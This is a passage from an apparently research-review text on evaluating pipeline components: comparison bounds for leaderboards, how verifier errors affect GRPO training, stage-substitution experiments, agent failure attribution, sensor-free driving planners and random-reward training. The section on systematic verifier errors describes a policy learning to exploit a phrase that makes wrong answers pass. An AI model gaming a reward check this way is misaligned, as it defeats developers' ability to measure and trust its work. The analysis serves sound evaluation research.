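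EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions because they might become possible in a new environment. DARD suits settings such as robotics, where the physics will probably stay the same, and it needs a good model of that physics. *STARC* adds that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a comparison that counts a reward's values in situations it never learned about and one that may not hold if the environment changes.

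### Comparing stages of different pipelines

A final score also mixes a stage's quality with the quality of its input. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* compares two literature-review writers, A with a quality of 0.8 and B with a quality of 0.5. A scored 0.16 and B scored 0.20, because A received 20% of the required papers and B received 40%. If both receive half of the papers, A scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and B scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A then leads by 0.15 instead of trailing by 0.04, a change of 0.19.

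An evaluator who can't give both writers the same papers can still limit how misleading the pipeline scores are. Moving A from 20% to 50% coverage changes its score by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Moving B from 40% to 50% changes its score by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In this example both scores rise, so the changes partly cancel and the discrepancy is 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19. If the evaluator knows only the size of each change and not its direction, the worst case is that they add up, giving 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29. The general form is

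discrepancy ≤ L_A × ε_A + L_B × ε_B

where ε is the distance between a stage's actual input and the common input, and L is the most that its score can change per unit of that distance. The full theorem adds terms for sudden cut-offs such as length limits, for later stages that alter the output before scoring, and for differences in the test procedure.

The theorem also requires that the recorded input include everything upstream that affects the stage, and that nothing bypass the stage on its way to the output. For example, if a writer could run its own searches, the recorded bundle of papers would no longer be its complete input. Unequal budgets must also be matched or counted.

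The bound leads to a rule for leaderboards. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator rejects comparisons whose bound exceeds a preset tolerance. For the remaining pairs, the evaluator names a winner only if the gap in scores exceeds the sampling error plus the bound. The observed gap between the two writers is 0.04, far below the bound of 0.29, so running more tasks would not settle which is better. If both writers received the same papers, the bound would be zero and enough tasks would establish A's lead of 0.15.

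The rule applies to claims about a stage. Someone who only wants the better complete system should choose B's pipeline, because its search stage is part of what they are choosing.

### What the test changed on a real leaderboard

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* applies the rule to seven published systems that write biomedical reviews, tested on 50 tasks. A standard analysis that accounted for related tasks and the number of comparisons found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs of systems. The new test did not support naming a winner in 11 pairs, including 7 of those 14. The other 7 winners stood.

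The refusals had two causes. Six pairs included DR-Tulu, which runs on a different language model from the rest. The other five paired LiRA, the top-ranked system, with systems that search for their own papers. Only LiRA had received the reference list of the human-written review used as the standard. For these five pairs, the bound was between 0.70 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median tolerance was 0.21.

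An attentive reader could have spotted both problems from a description of the systems, without using a theorem. The formal test mainly adds a consistent procedure and requires the evaluator to decide what counts as a fair comparison before seeing which system won.

The bound is very conservative. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave six of the systems' writing stages identical inputs on 20 tasks and compared the results with those of the complete pipelines. The bound held in all 420 comparisons when reports had matched lengths, but its median was 0.955 and the median discrepancy was only 0.060. In 44% of the comparisons the bound was 1 or more, and a bound that large rules out nothing. A refusal therefore means the evaluation can't exclude a misleading result, and the ranking may still be correct.

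Errors can grow from stage to stage because the sensitivities multiply along a pipeline. In simulated four-stage pipelines, the average discrepancy at the final stage was 0.685, while the bound was 1.465. Matching the inputs is much more informative than correcting for unequal inputs afterwards. Even the correction requires component measurements, since an evaluator can estimate a stage's sensitivity, L, only by running that stage on different inputs.

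### How random verifier errors weaken the signal

For verifiers, theory gives a more exact account of what happens between the training signal and the final score. Suppose that a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability FPR, the false-positive rate, and rejects each right answer with probability FNR, the false-negative rate. On average a right answer earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

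J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If the policy gets a fraction p of its answers right, the mean reward is FPR + J × p. Subtracting this mean, as GRPO does, leaves J × (1 − p) for a right answer and −J × p for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives this factor for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which verifier errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers then becomes J/σ. For a policy that gets a quarter of its answers right, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 2.31. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, J is 0.7 and the gap falls to 1.45, or 63%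 of its value with a perfect verifier.

Training makes right answers more likely if J is positive and wrong answers more likely if J is negative. If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so training favours neither. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that weak test suites in actual use still have a J well above zero.

Rad and colleagues conclude that a verifier's random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the final result. In their model, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy if the policy sometimes finds a right answer at the start. Training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. After unlimited training, the final score would therefore reveal only that the verifier's J had been positive.

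Real training stops much earlier, and it often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the reward's push away from the starting model but not the penalty's pull back toward it, so the policy settles closer to where it started. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their model. The final score then depends on the verifier's quality, the strength of the penalty and the starting model, and a developer who sees only the score cannot separate their effects.

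### Two verifiers with the same J

J does not fully describe a verifier, even when its errors are random. Compare a strict verifier, which rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, with a lenient verifier, which accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. For a policy that gets a quarter of its answers right:

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 70% |
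| False-negative rate | 70% | 0% |
| J | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answers that pass | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 100% | 32% |
| Gap in GRPO advantages (J/σ) | 1.14 | 0.72 |

With plain mean subtraction, both verifiers give the same average signal. GRPO's division by σ favours the strict one here, and Rad and colleagues' training runs with injected errors also came out slightly better with the strict verifier. The formula predicts that the two gaps become equal when the policy gets half its answers right, and that the lenient verifier gives the stronger signal beyond that point.

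These figures assume very large groups of answers. In a group of eight, the strict verifier would reject every answer about 54% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. The lenient verifier would accept all eight about 13% of the time. J alone doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should report the two error rates separately.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so every wrong answer must have the same chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

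Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept any answer containing a certain phrase, and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. A static audit would find an FPR of 1% and a J of 0.99, which looks excellent. But wrong answers with the phrase always pass, so training reinforces them as strongly as right ones. If the phrase spreads to half of the wrong answers, J falls to 0.5. If it spreads to all of them, J is zero and every answer passes. The verifier's error rate rises because the policy writes different answers, even though the verifier's code stays the same. If the errors had been random at the same initial rate, the policy would have had no phrase to learn.

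An average J can also hide differences between problems. If the answer key for one problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. J for that problem is then zero or negative, even if the average over the dataset is close to 1. Training can push the policy towards the key's wrong answer on that problem while the policy's overall accuracy rises.

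*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from controlled training runs that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the effect of systematic errors. Rad and colleagues' formulas can still give the direction of learning at a given moment if someone measures the current error rates on the policy's own answers, but they do not predict which phrases or formats a policy will discover. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, report that no comparable theory yet exists for errors a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO.

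## Experiments that replace or degrade one stage

An evaluator who can run a pipeline can also test a stage by replacing its output with a correct or deliberately damaged one, leaving the other stages unchanged, and recording how the final score changes. This estimates how a better or worse version of the stage would affect that particular system, whereas comparing whole pipelines on matched inputs ranks rival stages.

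Suppose a question-answering service receives 100 questions. Its search stage finds the right passage for 50 of them. Its answering stage gives 50 right answers when someone hands it the right passage every time, and it never answers correctly without the passage. The final score then depends on whether the two stages fail on the same questions:

| Where the two stages fail | Score now | With perfect search | With perfect answering | With both |
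|---|---|---|---|---|
| On different questions | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Independently of each other | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| On the same questions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, repairing either stage alone gains nothing, but repairing both gains 50 points. On the 50 hard questions, search misses the passage, and the answering stage would misread it even if search found it. An engineer who tried the repairs one at a time would probably abandon both. There is also no good way to divide the 50 points between the stages, because whichever repair comes second appears to produce the whole gain.

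### Repairing an image captioner by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and thorough experiment of this kind on a system that captions photographs. The system has three stages. A visual detector lists the objects and activities it finds, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model turns the list into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the photograph best.

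Crowd workers simulated better versions of each stage. They added and removed words in the detector's list, rejected captions that made no sense or read badly, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining stages, and asked workers to rate the new captions. All the repairs and ratings for 1,000 photographs cost $1,850.

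| Stage repaired | Photographs with a satisfactory caption | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the gain from repairing everything, so the repairs interacted only a little overall.

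The components interacted strongly on some photographs, and some repairs made the caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model wrote a caption about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting activities did not help even on average, as the share of satisfactory captions went from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence from the correct verb and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, slightly more than the 68.0% from correcting both objects and activities.

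These differences of about a point may be chance, but the teddy bear case has a clear mechanism. Nushi and colleagues add that a later stage may have adapted to an earlier stage's usual errors, as in self-driving systems. A lower score after a repair may therefore mean that the next stage needs work first, and doesn't show that the repaired output was wrong.

The repairs were also unequal. Workers could delete the language model's captions but could not write new ones, so the gain of 1.5 points probably understates what a better language model would achieve. To repair the reranker, people chose the final caption themselves, and other people rated it. Automatic rerankers may not come close to that performance. Even this repair was limited, because only 80.8% of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the top ten. The figures measure the room for improvement at each stage, but not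 the effort needed to achieve it. Nushi and colleagues also suggest testing partial repairs that use only some of the workers' corrections.

### Damaging the evidence in a language-model pipeline

Producing a damaged output is usually easier than producing a perfect one. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* describes a pipeline in which one language model, GLM-5.2, decides a case, audits the evidence behind the decision, and then handles the escalation of difficult cases. The 60 cases came from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each had a clean version and three damaged ones: a summary that had lost details, a version missing required elements, and one with conflicting information.

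A parser checked whether each output had the required format. Damaging the evidence raised the share that passed at every stage:

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Lossy summary | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Missing elements | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting information | 79% | 88% | 63% |

The three increases for missing elements are small enough to be chance. The other six are not.

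A second measure moved the opposite way. It counted an output as successful if it passed the format check and the model gave a positive judgement in a validity field. Every well-formed output met this standard on clean evidence, and none did on damaged evidence. All 141 well-formed audit outputs on damaged cases identified the damage, but none of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs reported a recovery. Across the whole pipeline, 17 of the 60 clean cases succeeded, compared with none of the 180 damaged ones.

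The zeros do not necessarily indicate poor performance, because success depends on the model's own judgement, and a model that correctly calls the evidence inadequate counts as having failed. Nobody compared the decisions with independently established right answers, and recovery may have required information that the pipeline no longer had. The clean pass rates were also low, which left plenty of room for an increase. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to use a format check to measure evidence quality, since in this pipeline the pass rate rose when the evidence got worse.

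### Scoring retrieval and answers separately

In a service that searches documents before answering, people can mark which documents each question requires. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends using these marks to score retrieval with a measure such as Recall@5, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first five results. Evaluators check the answers separately, including whether the cited documents support them. The test set should also include questions that the documents cannot answer, to test whether the system declines.

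Separate scores expose right answers that the system gave without the right documents. In an invented example with 100 questions, each of which needs one document:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the document | 50 | 10 |
| Search missed the document | 20 | 20 |

The end-to-end score is 70%, but search failed on 40 questions, and the model must have recalled the answers to 20 of those from training or guessed them. Supplying every missing document can therefore raise the score by at most 20 points. The substitution experiment correctly estimates what better search would gain on this test, but it understates how often search fails, which matters if the facts change. A model that learned last year's price in training will answer wrongly once the price goes up if search misses the new price list.

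Recall@5 measures retrieval, so it does not detect failures in the answering stage. In the report's own experiment, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, met the citation and content requirements in 26 of 30 document-based cases, but in only 9 after the experimenter added generic rules to the user's prompt. The 30 cases were variations on a smaller set of handwritten ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

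### Tracing an agent's failure to one step

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and each step builds on earlier ones. When it fails, developers want to know which step was responsible. Who&When, a dataset from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of several language-model agents working together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the decisive mistake, and models are tested on whether they identify the same agent and step.

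The first methods identified the right step in 25.5% and 8.8% of runs on the dataset's two parts, and the best later methods reach about 52% and 28%, according to figures collected in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Training a model specifically for the task can improve accuracy. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures labelled by replaying runs and injecting faults. It outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When.

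The step that caused a failure appears to be much harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. Five existing methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs but only 2.8% to 13.2% of the LongRCA Bench runs. A method designed for long runs found it in 24.1% of the LongRCA Bench runs. On a sample of 200 runs, replacing that method's underlying model raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and to 31.5% with Kimi K3. The two datasets also differ in their tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

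The labels are part of the difficulty. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently studied the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, but other labels may also have been reasonable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces a similar dataset, reports better initial agreement on steps, 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that models have looked poor at this task largely because benchmarks accept only one.

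Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handle airline and retail customers' requests by changing a database. They replayed each failed run to find the decisive step, the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent left the job unfinished while success was still possible, and the label marks where it stopped. As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the same rule did about as well as chance. The share of such failures varies widely and reached 87.4% for a different agent on telecom tasks, so a score for naming the step is hard to interpret without that share and the simple rule's score.

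### Planting faults in successful runs

Experimenters who create a fault know where it is. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made this way. To make each one, the experimenters replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error at the next step, and let the agent continue.

Planted faults can leave traces that natural faults don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step in isolation, so it can't check a claim against earlier events. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one text-game agent and in 95% of the runs of another system. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, scored 58.8% on the text game. In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the fault because of how the experimenters resumed the run.

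Models trained on these labels learned the side effect. They scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the fault. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Despite their excellent benchmark scores, the trained models would have been a poor tool for debugging real agents.

Experiments with planted faults also show how often a final score can miss a fault. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a system for improving the software around an agent, reports planting 3,868 single faults of fifteen kinds in runs that had originally succeeded. Only 35.7% of the altered runs failed, so a pass-or-fail score would have recorded no change in nearly two-thirds of them. The failure rate varied widely with the kind of fault. It was 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop and 0.4% for cutting the context short.

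Injecting two faults at once caused failure in 81.0% of runs. If each fault had independently caused failure 35.7% of the time, the failure rate would have been 1 − 0.643² = 59%. The higher rate suggests that an agent can often work around one fault but not two, although the faults injected in pairs may have been more harmful on average than those injected alone.

### Replaying a failure with one action changed

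Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by whether it works instead of whether it matches a label. A model reads a failed run, picks a step, and proposes one replacement action. The experimenters restore the exact situation before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. They also do the same with the original action, as a placebo. The score is

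success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo is essential because agents often succeed on a second try. Restarting at a random step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time.

The tasks come from a simulated online shop. In one failed run, the only fault in the final result was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The models proposed quite different repairs, including these:

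| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The first two changes are nine steps apart and both help, so a benchmark that accepts only one correct step would have marked at least one of them wrong. The third change made a correct refund incorrect, which shows why a plausible diagnosis needs testing.

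Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models over 62 failures, with +51.3 points. Its lead is not reliable, because no difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could pick any step and 28.1 when it had to pick the last, so always choosing the last step was a poor strategy here.

Five failures remained that no model repaired. Perhaps the models didn't find the right action, or some of these failures may need two changes, like the hard questions in the two-stage example. A test that allows only one change can't show whether two would work.

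### Stages with no perfect substitute

The captioning experiment worked because people can list the objects in a photograph and choose a good caption. For other stages, people can't supply a correct output to substitute. A self-driving car's planner has no single right path, and nobody can write out by hand the correct version of a learned vector that passes between two jointly trained parts. Replay requires an environment that the experimenter can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis built one for their experiment, but a developer can't undo an email sent to a real customer.

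Training signals are even harder to replace. An experimenter can swap one retrieved passage and rerun the answering stage in seconds, but swapping the reward model in RLHF means training the policy again. There is also no perfect reward model to swap in, because people disagree about which answers are better. Experimenters can still deliberately degrade a reward, or remove it, and check whether the trained policy performs worse.

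## Experiments that remove a component or randomise the reward

The most drastic way to degrade a component is to remove it or replace its output with noise. Such a run is a *negative control*, because the supposed cause of a result is missing and whatever remains must come from something else. If the end-to-end score does not drop, it was not measuring that component, so a high score is no evidence that the component works well.

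This conclusion applies only to one system on one test. The component may still do well by its own standard, or be very important in other conditions. The result also depends on how the component is removed. Switching it off in a finished system shows how much that system relies on it, while training a new system without it shows how high a system can score by other means. Researchers have done both with cameras in self-driving cars.

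### Planning a path without seeing the road

nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 driving scenes that cars with cameras and laser scanners recorded, mainly in Boston and Singapore. A planner receives the data from one moment and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. Evaluators usually report the average distance between that path and the human driver's, and the share of predicted paths that run into a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

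Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a planner that received no camera images or laser data. Its whole input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A small three-layer network turned these numbers into a path. VAD, which uses cameras, also receives data on the car's own motion, so it makes a good comparison:

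| Planner | Sees the road? | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Planner without sensors | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The planner without sensors had about 20% less error. VAD did better on collisions, but the difference was two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude because it divided the road into half-metre squares. About 2% of the human drivers' paths overlapped an obstacle at that resolution, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

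The command gives the planner a hint about the answer, because evaluators usually derive the command from the recording. "Left" means the human driver moved more than two metres left within the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an impractical toy, so its good score is evidence of a flaw in the test.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Nanjing University and NVIDIA, explains how such a planner can do so well. In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the car drives straight ahead, so its current speed almost determines its path. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD when it did not receive the car's motion data.

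Li and colleagues also altered the inputs of the finished VAD system without retraining it. They checked for collisions on a finer grid, so their collision rates differ from those above.

| Input to VAD | Object detection score | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Blank images | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Normal images, half the true speed | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |

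VAD's perception stage worked, since it detected objects until the images went blank. But the planner made little use of those detections and relied on speed as a shortcut. The rise in collisions suggests that the images helped somewhat. Still, an engineer who compared two perception modules by path error would learn very little about them. UAD also had a smaller path error than UniAD on nuScenes, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that UAD drives better.

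### Harder scenes and simulated driving

Li and colleagues blame the easy scenes in nuScenes and its narrow metrics, and do not conclude that researchers should stop testing on recordings. Recordings contain real traffic, whereas simulators still struggle to reproduce camera images and how other drivers would react. To support their diagnosis, they added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. Paths from a planner given only the car's motion and the command did so 2.93% of the time, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD, so this measure did favour the systems that used camera images.

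Their experiment with maps shows how easy scenes can hide a component's benefit. When they trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout as well, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate hid the improvement.

A planner can also do well on the road-edge measure by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and crossed the edge only 1.23% of the time. Reducing one type of error can also increase another. An extra step in UniAD that steers paths away from other road users lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

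nuPlan, a newer benchmark, scores planners both on predicting the human driver's path and on driving in a simulator. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that the two scores were inversely related. A simple rule-based driver did well in the simulator, while a small learned network predicted human paths better, even when it knew only the car's current state. Replacing nuScenes with another dataset therefore did not make path prediction a good measure of driving. Other measures on recorded data might still work, but this result weakens the view that easy scenes were the main problem.

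Scores in simulated driving also depend on which scenes are tested. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on rare situations such as jaywalkers and parked cars. The best planner, PDM-Closed, scored 42%, far below its earlier nuPlan results. PDM-Open, which takes no account of other vehicles, got past a parked car only because it failed to follow a curve in the lane. Its pass on this scene could therefore be mistaken for an ability to avoid parked cars.

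### Rewarding answers at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied a negative control to the training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, but replaced the usual check of the final answer with other rewards. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it had solved 49.4% before training.

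| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the instructions ask | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, the verifier signal J is zero, so in theory training should favour neither right nor wrong answers. Yet on this test, coin-toss rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, which was only 7.7 points larger. A developer whose verifier had broken and was returning random results could have seen that rise and concluded that the verifier worked.

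Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, although correct rewards clearly improved the OLMo2 models. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The contest has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

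A good explanation has to cover both the gain and its absence on other models and newer tests. Researchers have proposed several.

### Clipping in the update rule

GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how far one round of updates can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). In these experiments the limit was 20% in either direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping can favour some tokens. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to at most 60% in one round. For a token at 85% the limit would be an impossible 102%, so clipping doesn't restrict its increases. Random rewards could therefore push the policy towards what it already tends to do.

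Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about ten percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

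Shao and colleagues also induced the habit by making each answer begin with a sentence that proposes to use Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. This is good evidence that some of the gain from training came from an existing habit, and helps explain why the same reward did not help every model.

The evidence that clipping caused the shift is much weaker. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same model and training data and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that it contributed at most one-seventeenth as much to the updates as the unclipped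 signal. Results varied widely between repeated runs in both studies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, but add that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that clipping is not necessary for the gains, though it may contribute in some runs.

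### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its problems appeared in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Wu and colleagues tested for this by showing models only the first 60% of each problem. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often it gave the right answer to a problem it had not fully seen:

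| Test and model | Reproduced the rest | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.60% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.80% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems came from a version released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The contrast leaves little doubt that the model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't by itself show that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers.

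Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and inverting the correct reward made performance collapse. This fits the contamination explanation, but contamination may not be the only cause of the contrast with MATH-500. Unlike MATH-500, the new problems require precise arithmetic with long decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

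Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. They copied internal activity from a version trained on spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how far its accuracy recovered. The results suggested that the model begins to retrieve a memorised answer in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered its performance on contaminated problems, which is stronger evidence for recall than a correlation would be. Llama and OLMo models showed no comparable pattern.

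They also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, where recall is unlikely. Accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had learned to present its solutions better. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems. Recalled answers alone don't easily explain this result either, so the model may have memorised methods as well as answers.

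### A starting score that was too low

The gain also depends on the score before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with its official chat template, the standard text around a question, than without it. They conclude that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template and returning to a level it could already reach without one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that the starting scores in this and similar studies differ from those in standardised evaluations.

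An artificially low starting score would inflate the gain from correct rewards too. It could hide differences between rewards if most of the improvement comes from learning to respond properly to the prompt, which many rewards can bring about.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination, because the rewards do them less damage. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are right. Compared with a perfect verifier, random rewards cost the right answers an average of

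n × (G − n) / G

in total reward, measured relative to the group's mean. In a group of 16, the cost is 4 if eight answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are right.

The lost signal is also 1.75 if only two answers are right, because the formula gives the entire signal that a perfect verifier would have provided. A strong model loses little because a group with few wrong answers provides little signal even with a perfect verifier. Chen and colleagues add that when most answers are right, wrongly rewarded answers account for less of the damage. Their argument can explain why strong models stay stable under random rewards, but does not clearly explain why they should improve.

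Their experiments show that the effect is not unique to Qwen. Random rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though that run later broke down. Runs with clipping brought comparable gains. But Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the stronger reasoning model show contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment does not establish whether the gains depend on the model's strength or on memorised test problems.

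### Two models, identical answers and rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of a model's answers explains the gain. They took two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of its main pretraining. The other came from slightly later, after some further training on higher-quality and more task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of answers, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with the same random rewards. They ran every combination 16 times:

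| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

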